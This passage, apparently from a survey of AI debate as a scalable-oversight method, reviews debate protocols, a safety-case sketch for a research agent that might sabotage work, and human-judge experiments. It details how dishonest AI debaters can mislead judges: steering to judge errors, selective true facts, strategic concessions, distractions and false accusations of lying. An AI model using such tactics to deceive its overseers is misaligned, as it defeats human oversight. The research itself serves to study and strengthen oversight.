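Li and colleagues choose the branch by a weighted random draw, which Bob carries out. This is harmless with a perfect judge because an honest Alice wins on every branch. With a fallible judge, a dishonest Bob would rather choose the branch himself, so the debaters would need a draw that neither controls, such as the two-number method from doubly-efficient debate.

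| Who chooses the next subclaim | How a dishonest debater could exploit the judge's errors | Evidence for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The dishonest debater | Pick any disputed point that the judge gets wrong | Used in OpenAI's human debates, as a deliberately hard test |
| A randomly selected debater | Steer whenever it gets the choice | Developed during OpenAI's human debates, without published win rates |
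| The opponent | Attack a true step that the judge will reject | Proofs that assume a reliable judge |
| The prover | Defend a false step that the judge will accept | Proof that assumes a reliable judge |
| A random draw that neither controls | Design subclaims that lead to such questions, then rely on luck | Proof that assumes a reliable judge |

### A judge who is right 99% of the time

Suppose an honest debater's correct argument ends in 300 simple questions, and all 300 answers must be right. The dishonest opponent can lead the debate to any of them. The judge is wrong on 1% of questions, so an auditor who tests the judge on a random sample finds about 99% accuracy. If the errors are independent, the chance that the judge is wrong on at least one of the 300 is

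1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

On average, the judge would get three of the questions wrong, and the dishonest debater needs only one of them to win. If it knows which ones they are, it can win 95% of such debates. If the question were picked uniformly at random instead, the honest debater would lose only about 1% of the time.

The opponent's chance would fall to 5% only if the judge were wrong on no more than about one question in 5,850. Confirming that error rate with 95% confidence would take an audit in which the judge answered about 17,500 random questions without a mistake.

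During training, debaters may discover the judge's weak points, because arguments that exploit them earn rewards. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar problem with research by AI agents, where optimisation concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Auditing a judge on ordinary questions could therefore make it look much more reliable than it would be in debates between trained opponents.

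The danger of steering also depends on whether the judge's errors are independent. If all 300 questions depend on the same difficult concept, the judge might get all of them right in 99% of such arguments and all of them wrong in the other 1%. Steering would then make little difference, but checking more branches wouldn't reveal the mistake. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that debate and related methods may fail on loosely defined tasks because they lack a good way to combine correlated evidence.

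Random errors are much easier to deal with than shared misconceptions. Suppose each person independently has a 10% chance of misreading a question. If eleven people answer it and the majority decides, the verdict is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But if 60% of people share a misconception, adding judges makes the result worse. A majority of eleven people chosen at random will be wrong about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

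The mathematics of debate has no way to recognise such misconceptions. Theorists want their results to "relativise", meaning that the results hold whichever black box the debaters and the judge consult, even one that gives false answers.

### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

One proposal is to reward only arguments that would survive the judge's mistakes. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post for the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions in a particular mix, μ, but that nobody knows which ones.

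Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the mix, and he may replace the judge's answers to them with any answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any such set. The judge's real mistakes form one such set, so her argument would survive those too.

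In the example with 300 questions, suppose the mix consists of just those questions, equally weighted, and ε is 1%. Bob may then replace three answers. If Alice needs all 300 answers to support her, he can defeat her by replacing one. If she needs only a majority and 200 support her, she still has 197 after he replaces three. Like the limit on sensitivity, this rule protects the judge by ruling out arguments that a few errors could overturn.

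The guarantee depends on which mix of questions is chosen. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally face from the questions trained debaters bring to the judge. Suppose people normally face a million questions, all equally common, and the judge is wrong on 10,000 of them. The 1% assumption is then true for the questions people normally face. But if debaters learn to end nearly every debate on one of those 10,000 questions, the judge will nearly always be wrong.

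Researchers could close this gap by measuring the judge's errors on the questions that debaters actually use, which they can always observe by running the trained debaters. They would still have to assume that the judge gets all but a fraction ε of these questions right.

A very broad mix can also make the rule too strict. With a million questions and an ε of 1%, Bob may replace 10,000 answers, enough to include all 300 in Alice's argument. She then loses however good her argument is. Wei Dai made this objection in a comment on the post, using the example of whether a particular computer program ever stops running. Only a tiny fraction of all questions about programs are relevant to that question, so Bob could replace every relevant answer. The objection depends on Bob choosing which answers to replace after he sees the question under debate.

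Bob can't write out a list of thousands or millions of questions, so Irving proposes saving a copy of him, called Cliff, at the start. Whenever the debate needs an answer from the judge, Cliff decides whether to reject it and is then reset to the saved state. Bob can replace the answer only if Cliff rejects it. The protocol also tests Cliff on random questions from the mix to make sure he doesn't reject too many. As in cross-examination, Cliff can't adapt his answers to later events in the debate.

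Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard. Irving considered building up Cliff's decisions as the debate progresses, but different branches may depend on the same question, so it isn't clear how to divide the allowed rejections among the branches. It is also unclear how much of the guarantee would still hold for debaters with limited computing power. The post reports no experiments.

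Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε for questions without known answers. Irving suggested comparing ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time, although this requires knowing the right mix of questions. He also suggested raising ε until the AI system can no longer make progress on useful work, then lowering it slightly. He conceded that this "isn't amazing". It bases the margin for human error on how much error the system can tolerate, and the judge's real error rate may be higher.

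### What a safety case requires of human judgement

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to sabotage it. Developers would train the agent through debate, with a model imitating human judges. They assume that random errors in judging will average out over training, so they concentrate on systematic ones.

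It requires limits on how far human answers systematically differ from the truth and how far the model's imitation systematically differs from those answers.

Buhl and colleagues suggest supporting the claim about people with trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with known answers. In other fields, researchers could at least check whether judgements look reasonable or show known biases. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, that people may have biases nobody has identified, and that researchers don't know how small the error has to be.

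Past experiments may also make human oversight look better than it is. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods had seemed to succeed, and concluded that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. Evaluators' advantage in knowledge shrinks as models improve.

The claim about the imitation could fail if the judge model deliberately misrepresents human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues would try to show that the model can't do this, but they don't know whether that argument would work for a sufficiently capable judge.

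The sketch reduces the demands on the judge by limiting the agent to technical questions about AI research and excluding value judgements. According to the sketch, this should make judges' moral and emotional biases matter less, but not their faulty reasoning. If judges see only the last question on a branch, a debater can also define a word differently on different branches without any judge noticing. Cross-examination guards against this, but the sketch uses prover-estimator debate, which doesn't.

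The sketch also allows for occasional errors. It assumes that every error does as much harm as possible, and argues that sabotage would take more errors than the agent could make before developers reset it. When the agent finishes a research paper, a second version of the model debates several times whether the paper is sound, and developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If a flawed paper has a 10% chance of passing each debate by luck, its chance of passing ten independent debates is one in ten billion. But if it passes because the judges share a misconception, it may pass all ten.

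Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest requirements to meet, and they don't think the overall argument is strong with current techniques. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the same institute, UK AISI, lists systematic human error as a problem to solve, with causes ranging from limited attention to moral blind spots.

One remedy in the sketch is to let debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. Irving's rule is a version of this with a fixed limit on how much Bob can reject. Without a limit, a dishonest debater could block every question it expected to lose.

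## Conceding points and choosing which truths to tell

In OpenAI's structured debates, a dishonest debater could avoid scrutiny of an objection by accepting it, because the debate would then move on. A debater can also mislead by choosing which true facts to present, or can defend a correct answer in a way that also gives the judge some other belief. None of these strategies needs a false statement, so the honest debater may have no lie to expose.

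### What a concession tells the judge

Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues described, a debater either cedes or challenges each objection to its argument. A ceded objection becomes part of that argument. If no challenged objection remains, the judge compares the arguments as they stand and has to interpret the concessions. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that they would probably have accepted any ceded objection if it had been debated, and that nobody had left out an obvious objection they would probably have accepted.

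The researchers were "pretty sure" that this instruction was wrong. In their example, a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection that has a better than 10% chance of success. The honest debater should challenge the objection only if that gives a better chance of winning than conceding it.

Suppose an objection to the honest debater's argument would succeed 30% of the time. If the honest debater challenges it and the debate continues on that point, their chance of winning falls from 90% to 70%. If conceding would leave them an 85% chance, they should concede. The judge then assumes that the objection was probably sound, although the honest debater would have defeated it 70% of the time.

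The assumption about missing objections can fail in the same way. An honest debater with a 90% chance of winning has no reason to raise an objection that would succeed only 80% of the time, because the opponent could challenge it and raise its own chance of winning from 10% to 20%. So the judge may never hear an objection that would probably have succeeded.

Barnes and colleagues had no replacement for the instruction, because what a concession means depends on how the judge treats concessions. If an honest debater would still have an 85% chance of winning after conceding, it should concede any objection that has more than a 15% chance of success. If the judge punishes concessions more, so that conceding leaves only a 60% chance of winning, it should concede only objections with more than a 40% chance of success. A harsher judge therefore sees fewer concessions, and each one is stronger evidence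 of a real flaw.

A dishonest debater can also concede points to move the debate away from the crux. Suppose the honest debater raises two objections, one about the crux and one about a detail that the judge is likely to misunderstand. The dishonest debater can concede the first and challenge the second, so that the second decides the debate. If the honest debater raises only the first objection, the dishonest debater can concede it and try to move the debate to one of its own objections.

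Conceding a point is risky if it means admitting a lie, because OpenAI told its judges to rule against a debater caught lying. It is safer to concede an omission or an exception.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes cumulative scoring to make honest concessions worthwhile. In a zero-sum debate, a losing debater has reason to attack every opposing argument, however slim the chance of success. With cumulative scores, a debater does better by conceding than by continuing a dishonest argument, and one dishonest answer creates no incentive to give another. The proposal assumes that every dishonest argument has a reply that defeats it. But honest arguments may also have replies that convince the judge at first, so honesty may not be the only stable strategy.

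### Do people trust a speaker who admits weaknesses?

Conceding a point might make a debater seem fair-minded and its other claims more believable. Some critic models trained to win debates have learned to agree first and attack afterwards. Psychologists have studied how concessions affect people by comparing one-sided messages, which argue only for a position, with two-sided messages, which also mention arguments against it.

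*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis of such experiments. In 42 studies, two-sided messages that answered the opposing arguments were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of 0.08. If half of all participants were persuaded, a correlation of that size would mean that the two-sided messages persuaded about 54% of people and the one-sided messages about 46%. In another 65 studies, messages that mentioned opposing arguments without answering them were slightly less persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of −0.05.

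Results also vary widely between studies. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) pooled all 107 comparisons, with 20,111 people, and found an average correlation of almost exactly zero. It estimated that the correlation in a new study would usually fall between −0.28 and 0.27. At either extreme, one kind of message would persuade about 64% of people and the other about 36%. A debater therefore can't count on a concession to help, and one might seriously hurt its case.

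These findings don't clearly favour the dishonest side. *Playing with Fire* (Stanchi, 2008) reviewed the research for lawyers and concluded that an advocate should usually volunteer a weakness and rebut it early, but that an advocate who has no good rebuttal may do better to keep quiet. A dishonest debater has no sound rebuttal on the crux, so this advice would lead it to concede smaller points instead. An honest debater will more often have a good rebuttal.

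Some lawyers argue against volunteering weaknesses. According to "sponsorship theory", jurors expect lawyers to present the best case they can, so they assume any damaging fact a lawyer brings up is important. On this view, a lawyer whose client claims employment discrimination shouldn't mention that a previous employer fired the client. If the other side brings it up, the lawyer can still argue it is irrelevant.

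Mock trials have tested the opposite tactic, stealing thunder, in which one side reveals damaging information before its opponent does. These trials are closer to AI debate than most persuasion studies, because the jurors hear both sides. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) gave 257 students one of three versions of an assault trial. The first contained no damaging evidence about the defendant, the prosecutor introduced it in the second, and the defence lawyer mentioned it before the prosecutor repeated it in the third. In a second experiment, 148 students heard a negligence case in which damaging evidence about the plaintiff's main witness was absent, came from the opposing lawyer, or came from the witness himself. In both experiments, disclosing the evidence first significantly reduced the harm it did, apparently by making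 the disclosing side more credible.

*Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003) found that the tactic worked even when the lawyer didn't play down the evidence, and whether or not the opponent also mentioned it. Mock jurors reinterpreted the evidence as less damaging. But the tactic stopped working when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the other side had used it on them.

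That is good for AI debate, because an honest debater can expose the tactic in one short sentence. Another mock-jury experiment, *How Processing Resources Shape the Influence of Stealing Thunder on Mock-Juror Verdicts*, found that the tactic reduced guilty verdicts only when jurors could not think carefully about the case. A careful debate judge may therefore be fairly resistant, but a rushed one, like many of the crowd workers in OpenAI's early debates, may not be.

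Public relations research gives mixed guidance on whether a debater would gain by confessing a weakness. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that organisations benefited from announcing their own bad news when readers weren't explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. Debate judges know that both sides want to win, so this benefit may not carry over. But *Softening the blow* (2013) found that self-disclosure helped only companies that already had a poor reputation. A judge who knows that one debater may be lying might similarly distrust both from the start, in which case each could gain by confessing.

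The wording of a confession also affects how much people trust the person confessing. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) describes six experiments about a politician or doctor who had done something wrong. People rated him as more trustworthy and credible if he also explained why he was confessing or how he had discovered the problem, even if he revealed nothing more about the wrongdoing and did nothing to repair the damage. A debater could similarly gain trust by talking about its own honesty without adding anything the judge could check.

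These experiments measured changes in verdicts or impressions, not whether people's judgements became less accurate, so they don't show that selective concession helps a dishonest debater more than an honest one. Teaching judges to distrust all concessions would penalise honest debaters, who ought to concede correct objections.

### True facts before a judge with limited attention

A debater can also mislead without conceding anything, as OpenAI's experts did when they built misleading frameworks out of true claims. Kovařík and Carey (2019) studied the simplest form of this in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, using a mathematical model called feature debate. The world consists of many features, like the pixels in the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues. Both debaters know the value of every feature, and each answers a question about the features. They then take turns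 revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N.

The judge can check a feature, so lying about one doesn't help a debater. After each turn, the judge correctly updates the probability of each possible answer, but doesn't consider why the debater chose that fact. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

The honest debater can reveal every relevant feature without help, and so lead the judge to the correct answer, if that answer depends on at most N features, but with N + 1 the judge's final belief can be as wrong as possible.

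Suppose three switches are all on, and the judge initially thinks each is equally likely to be on or off. The table shows how confident the judge is in the correct answer, "yes", as the honest debater reveals the switches.

| Switches revealed | "Are all three on?" | "Is an odd number of them on?" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

The honest debater can prove either answer when each side has three turns. But when each side has only two, the dishonest debater can spend both on true facts about something else, and the judge never gets past 50%. The switches in the odd-number question matter only in combination, so the judge learns nothing about the answer from the first two facts.

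The judge's expectations can make this much worse. Suppose the judge thinks each switch has only a 1% chance of being on. After learning that two are on, the judge is still only 1% confident that all three are. When the question is whether an odd number are on, the judge's confidence in "yes" starts at about 3%, jumps to 98% after learning that one switch is on, drops to 1% after the second and reaches 100% after the third. If each debater has one turn, whoever speaks last wins. An honest debater who goes first can reveal a switch that is on, but the opponent can then truthfully reveal another.

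Kovařík and Carey suggest a test based on this. If reversing the speaking order would greatly change the result, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. But the test misses some failures, such as the example with evenly balanced expectations and two turns each, where confidence stays at 50% whichever side goes first.

A judge who paid attention to what the debaters left out could do better. A debater arguing that the three switches aren't all on could win by revealing one that is off, so if that debater talks about something else, all three are probably on. As with concessions, though, the judge has to know what each debater would have done if the facts were different. Sometimes the judge can't learn anything from what is left out. With five switches and two turns each, the debaters together can't reveal enough to settle whether an odd number is on, so neither has a decisive fact to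 hold back.

The model also makes the honest debater's job unrealistically hard by forbidding general claims. In an ordinary debate, the honest debater could say in one sentence that all five switches are on. To dispute this, the opponent would have to name one that is off, which the judge could check. Kovařík and Carey consider general claims an especially promising addition to the model, because debaters would have to stay consistent with them and opponents could prove them false.

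### Distractions and one-sided evidence

A dishonest debater can also use true facts to waste the opponent's turns. In one version of feature debate, the world contains unlikely problems and equally unlikely facts that resolve them. For example, a debater might truthfully report that a laboratory contaminated a batch of samples. The judge loses confidence in the result until the other debater uses a turn to explain that the laboratory noticed, threw the batch away and repeated the tests.

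Suppose each debater has ten turns and can state one fact per turn, and the honest debater needs five facts to prove its answer. The dishonest debater uses two turns to make true statements, each raising a problem that takes three facts to resolve. The honest debater now needs 11 turns. OpenAI's character limits made flooding difficult, but this strategy needs very few words. It is dangerous when a problem takes much less time to raise than to resolve.

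The judge is more likely to reach the right answer when every fact is independent evidence, meaning that its effect on the judge doesn't depend on which other facts the judge has heard. Each debater then does best by presenting its strongest evidence first, and the order in which the debaters speak makes no difference. The judge's error depends on how much evidence each side didn't have time to present.

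The error can still be large. Suppose the judge starts at even odds. Ten facts each double the odds in favour of an answer, and two others each divide those odds by eight. Together, the facts support the answer by 1,024 to 64, or 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. But if each debater has two turns, the judge hears both of the strong facts against the answer and only two of the ten for it. The odds are then 4 to 64, a probability of about 6%. The odds don't favour the answer until each debater has seven turns.

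The judge can sometimes estimate how much is missing. If both sides present their evidence from strongest to weakest, no later fact from either side can be stronger than the last one it presented. A judge who also knows how many facts bear on the question can calculate the most the unheard evidence could change the answer. In the model, the judge can also end the debate once the losing side can no longer catch up. To do this in a real debate, the judge would have to know how strong each fact is and that the facts are independent.

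Kovařík and Carey also considered a separate debate about whether a debater is presenting evidence fairly, but warned that this question could be harder to judge than the original one. To decide whether a debater has left out something important, the judge may need to understand most of the evidence that the debate was supposed to save them from reading.

### Correct verdicts with side effects

A debater may also want to influence the judge on a question the debate isn't supposed to settle. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater correctly argues that it is and wins, but chooses evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the correct verdict and may also come away with an opinion about who is to blame. The opponent had no reason to dispute the suggestion, because it didn't affect who won.

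A correct conclusion usually has more than one valid argument for it, so the debater can choose which true claims to make, how to frame them and what order to put them in. Holland and colleagues cite *Lying with Truths* by Hu and colleagues (2026) as evidence that the risk is practical. The paper shows how language models can manipulate beliefs without relying on directly false claims.

Their own proof covers the small biases that doubly-efficient debate has to tolerate in a debater's probability estimates. With these biases, the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what it would be with exact estimates. The information the biases convey to the judge accumulates over the rounds, up to a limit set by how uncertain the judge was at the start. Larger biases convey more but also make the debater more likely to lose.

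Stronger rewards for accuracy might not solve the problem. If the debater gains enough from influencing the judge, it may still give up some of its reward for accurate estimates.

Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge a pattern of estimates as well as a single one. Random errors tend to cancel out over many rounds, but a steady bias in one direction doesn't. The smallest bias the opponent can reliably expose shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds checked, so a check of 100 rounds can catch a bias about a tenth the size of the smallest that a one-round check can catch. In their analysis, a debater with a steady bias large enough for the check to catch wins at most one debate in 150, while an unbiased debater defending a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time.

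A longer check gives the judge more work. Smaller biases also remain possible, and their total effect still grows with the debate's length unless the check covers more rounds too. Developers could shorten debates, limit who sees the transcripts or make debaters report less precise estimates, but they would need to test how each change affects the accuracy of verdicts.

Even a very long check would catch only persistent errors in the estimates. If the debater misleads only by choosing which accurate evidence about the bridge to present, there is no error for the check to catch.

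## Controlled studies with human judges

Since 2022, several groups have staged debates on questions with known answers and counted how often human judges chose correctly. Most have used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mainly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The debaters know the story, and the judge has had little or no chance to read it. Because the stories are invented, judges can rarely work out the answer from general knowledge.

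### Judges who could look at the story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger if that answer was wrong. The 194 judges were crowd workers who had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. Depending on the round, they saw the story alone, with both sides' quotations, or with both sides' quotations and arguments.

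About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had fooled hurried readers in earlier tests and that careful readers had judged the best of the wrong options. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. Quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

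Judges also tended to favour the side that gave them more to read. An extra ten words in an argument made them about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, and an extra quotation made them 4.2 points more likely. Honest and dishonest arguments were about equally long, so this didn't favour either side overall, but a debater with no length limit could exploit it. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of judges said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

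These writers never replied to one another. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. Its 16 judges were the better half of a group of 32 and had up to five minutes for each decision. With arguments and counter-arguments, judges were right 72.2% of the time, wrong 20.7% of the time, and abstained on the rest. With only the story and quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it nearly disappeared when the researchers paid judges more to abstain if unsure.

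The researchers also read a sample of the arguments closely. Writers defending a correct answer mostly pointed to facts in the story, while those defending a false one sometimes lied or took facts out of context. In one story, an alien ship wants to deliver its human passengers to its masters unharmed. A dishonest writer claimed the masters were bounty hunters, whom the story never mentions. The writer quoted the ship's real concern for its passengers and added that bounty hunters typically want their captives undamaged. In the next round, another writer defending the same false answer called the honest argument deceptive.

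### An opponent who can supply the missing passage

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University withheld the story from the judges. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from the university's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software highlighted as genuine. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly reduced their score.

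The comparison condition was consultancy, in which an adviser argued to the judge without an opponent and defended the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the team introduced consultancy only after about four months of debates, and the mix of participants changed over that time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with copies of GPT-4-Turbo. Debates lasted three rounds, with a 900-word limit on the whole transcript, and the software again marked which quotations were genuine. In the main test, 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The table compares the human judges with AI judges.

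| | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

In consultancy, the dishonest side usually won by withholding evidence. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of wrong verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of the consultant. Khan and colleagues found the same in 74% of theirs. Their dishonest consultants quoted passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided those that refuted it. Judges asked for contrary evidence, but when none appeared, they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or it didn't exist.

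Seeing more evidence didn't protect judges in consultancy. Human consultants quoted an average of 402 characters per round, compared with 362 for the two debaters combined, and by the end had revealed 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5% in debates. But the judges had no one with a reason to quote the passages the consultant left out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position.

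The comparison with consultants is deliberately harsh, because the consultant is wrong half the time. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time and overall accuracy was 74%, so judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. If judges behaved the same way with a consultant who was right nine times in ten, they would be right about 85% of the time, as often as in the debates, so debate's advantage is in the cases where the consultant is wrong.

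Michael and colleagues suggest that debate helped here but not in the studies by Parrish and colleagues partly because the earlier judges could learn more by skimming the story than from the arguments. They also suggest that judges benefit from asking questions, and that debaters lie less when another round is always possible. But Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds and found the same accuracy whether or not judges could ask questions, so access to the story is the likelier explanation. The studies also used different comparisons. Judges in the 2022 studies had both sides' quotations even when they saw no arguments, whereas a judge in consultancy sees only what one side chooses to quote.

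### How dishonest debaters won

Both teams read the debates that judges had decided wrongly and recorded what contributed to each error. An error could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The figures for human debaters come from only about two dozen debates.

| What contributed to the wrong verdict | Human debaters (Michael and colleagues) | AI debaters (Khan and colleagues) |
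|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| Judge missed or misread an argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | Length was fixed |
| Honest debater didn't answer the opponent's points | 21% | 26% |
| Correct answer was hard to show by quotation | Not recorded | 26% |
| Correct answer was only implied by the story | 4% | 14% |
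| Debate was hard to follow | 4% | 9% |

The dishonest debater still relied mainly on selective quotation, but in a debate this worked mostly when the honest debater failed to respond. Khan and colleagues often found that the story contained a passage that would have proved the correct answer or refuted the opponent, but the honest debater never used it. Sometimes the honest debater repeated a quotation it had already used instead.

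Both teams therefore expect debate to improve as debaters do. Some evidence supports this, since human judges were less accurate when Khan and colleagues used weaker models as debaters. But stronger models will also be better at defending wrong answers, and Michael and colleagues say researchers still need to test which effect is larger.

About a third of the errors with human debaters happened because judges ended the debate too soon. In 25% of the errors, the judge stopped after the opening statements, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge changed their mind and ended the debate at once, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning. Ending early helps a dishonest debater whose claim sounds decisive but wouldn't survive a reply. The rules could easily address this by requiring one more round after the opening statements and after any change of mind.

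Falsely accusing the honest debater of lying can also work. Judges usually ruled against anyone caught lying, although, unlike OpenAI's judges, they hadn't been told to. In some debates this hurt the honest debater, either because the dishonest one persuaded the judge that the honest one had lied or because the honest one had misread the story. At least one honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

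The studies provide little evidence about stalling, because neither design gave a dishonest debater much chance to win by exhausting the judge. The New York judges could stop whenever they liked, and the AI debates always ended after three rounds. Debates between people averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4 for consultancies, and neither team listed deliberate delay as a cause of error.

Many of the judges' errors seem to have been individual lapses. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six people's verdicts on the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Voting couldn't have raised accuracy this much if most judges had held the same misconceptions.

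### Judges with beliefs of their own

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges on claims about COVID-19, because people have opinions to defend on that subject, which they don't when they read an unfamiliar story. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge whether factual claims were true, such as a claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with reference sources to cite. Judges could ask questions over three rounds.

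Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Nearly all of debate's advantage over consultancy came from judges with mainstream views, whose accuracy rose by 6.9 points in debates and fell by 7.5 in consultancies. Sceptics improved in both, with no statistically significant difference between the two methods.

In the consultancies, a single adviser argued to the judge without an opponent. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge switched in about half of 140 sessions. Consultants arguing for the right answer converted about three quarters of the judges who had started out wrong. That advantage for the right answer was not large enough to make a lone adviser safe. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies,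 compared with 8.6% of debates.

Debate was less effective at correcting judges who were confident in their mistakes. It changed the minds of 61.5% of mistaken judges whose initial confidence was below 40%, but only 33.3% of those whose initial confidence was 70% or more. A dishonest debater arguing for what the judge already firmly believes therefore starts with an advantage that takes no skill to exploit.

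Rahman and colleagues had two AI models label the debaters' persuasion techniques. Citing conflicting evidence was by far the most common, appearing in about two thirds of debates, while emotional appeals and attempts to build rapport were rare. Because the study didn't analyse why individual verdicts went wrong, these labels show which techniques the debaters used but not which ones misled anyone.

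Carro and colleagues tested beliefs without giving the debaters a hidden text or a way to prove a quotation was genuine. Each participant judged a single dispute between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Of the 92 people who read a debate and were then asked about the same point, about 21% switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4% switched the other way. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

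The benefit of debate may be smaller than that comparison suggests. Two more groups read debates before discussing them with others. After reading, one group had improved by 11 points and the other by 4, but neither gain was statistically significant. Prior beliefs also remained influential. Among people who began with a mistaken general view of the topic, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, which is still worse than guessing.

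One of the debates shows what a dishonest debater can do when the judge can't check any claims. The question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research and then lost interest. The honest debater cited Concorde, the supersonic airliner that entered service in 1976. The dishonest one replied that nobody had yet built a reliable commercial supersonic aircraft, and that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". A judge who remembers Concorde will reject this at once, but any other judge hears two confident accounts and has no way to test either.

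### What verified quotations change

Judges were right in 84% to 88% of debates about stories they couldn't see, where debaters used verified quotations, 70% of debates about COVID-19 with cited sources, and 58% of the debates without checkable sources. The questions, debaters and judges also differed, so missing evidence can't explain the whole drop. Khan and colleagues isolated the effect of quotations, but only with an AI judge. Accuracy fell when debaters couldn't quote, because lying became easier. It was highest when they could only quote, so explaining the evidence helped the dishonest side more than the honest one.

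This agrees with Parrish and colleagues' finding that quotations helped people and arguments didn't. Human judges may rely on quotations in the same way, since 81% of those who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues said they mostly based their decisions on them. The researchers warn that without verification, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to find out.

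Verified quotations also help explain why Michael and colleagues didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. The stories average about 28,000 characters, and both debaters have the full text. If one makes a false claim about the plot, the other can often find a passage that contradicts it, and the judge then has to read only a sentence or two. In complexity theory terms, the correct answer usually has a short proof, so the honest debater doesn't need a long chain of reasoning and can refute a dishonest debater's long chain with a single quotation.

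Judges of OpenAI's physics debates had no such shortcut, because there was no agreed text to quote. Michael and colleagues add that the OpenAI team was looking for the limits of debate. The New York judges also reported probabilities, so a confusing debate could leave a judge near 50% instead of forcing a choice. The two findings are therefore compatible, and debate's success on reading comprehension gives little reason to expect obfuscated arguments to fail in physics or mathematics.

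Some correct answers had no short proof, even though the debaters could quote from a text. A question about a story's mood, for example, may depend on many small details. Parrish and colleagues found that the two sides were more evenly matched on questions of interpretation. Without a short proof, the honest debater knows the answer but can't point to anything that settles it, much as if the opponent had obfuscated. Michael and colleagues expect the same difficulty with expert intuition and other knowledge that comes from many examples.

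### How strong the dishonest side was

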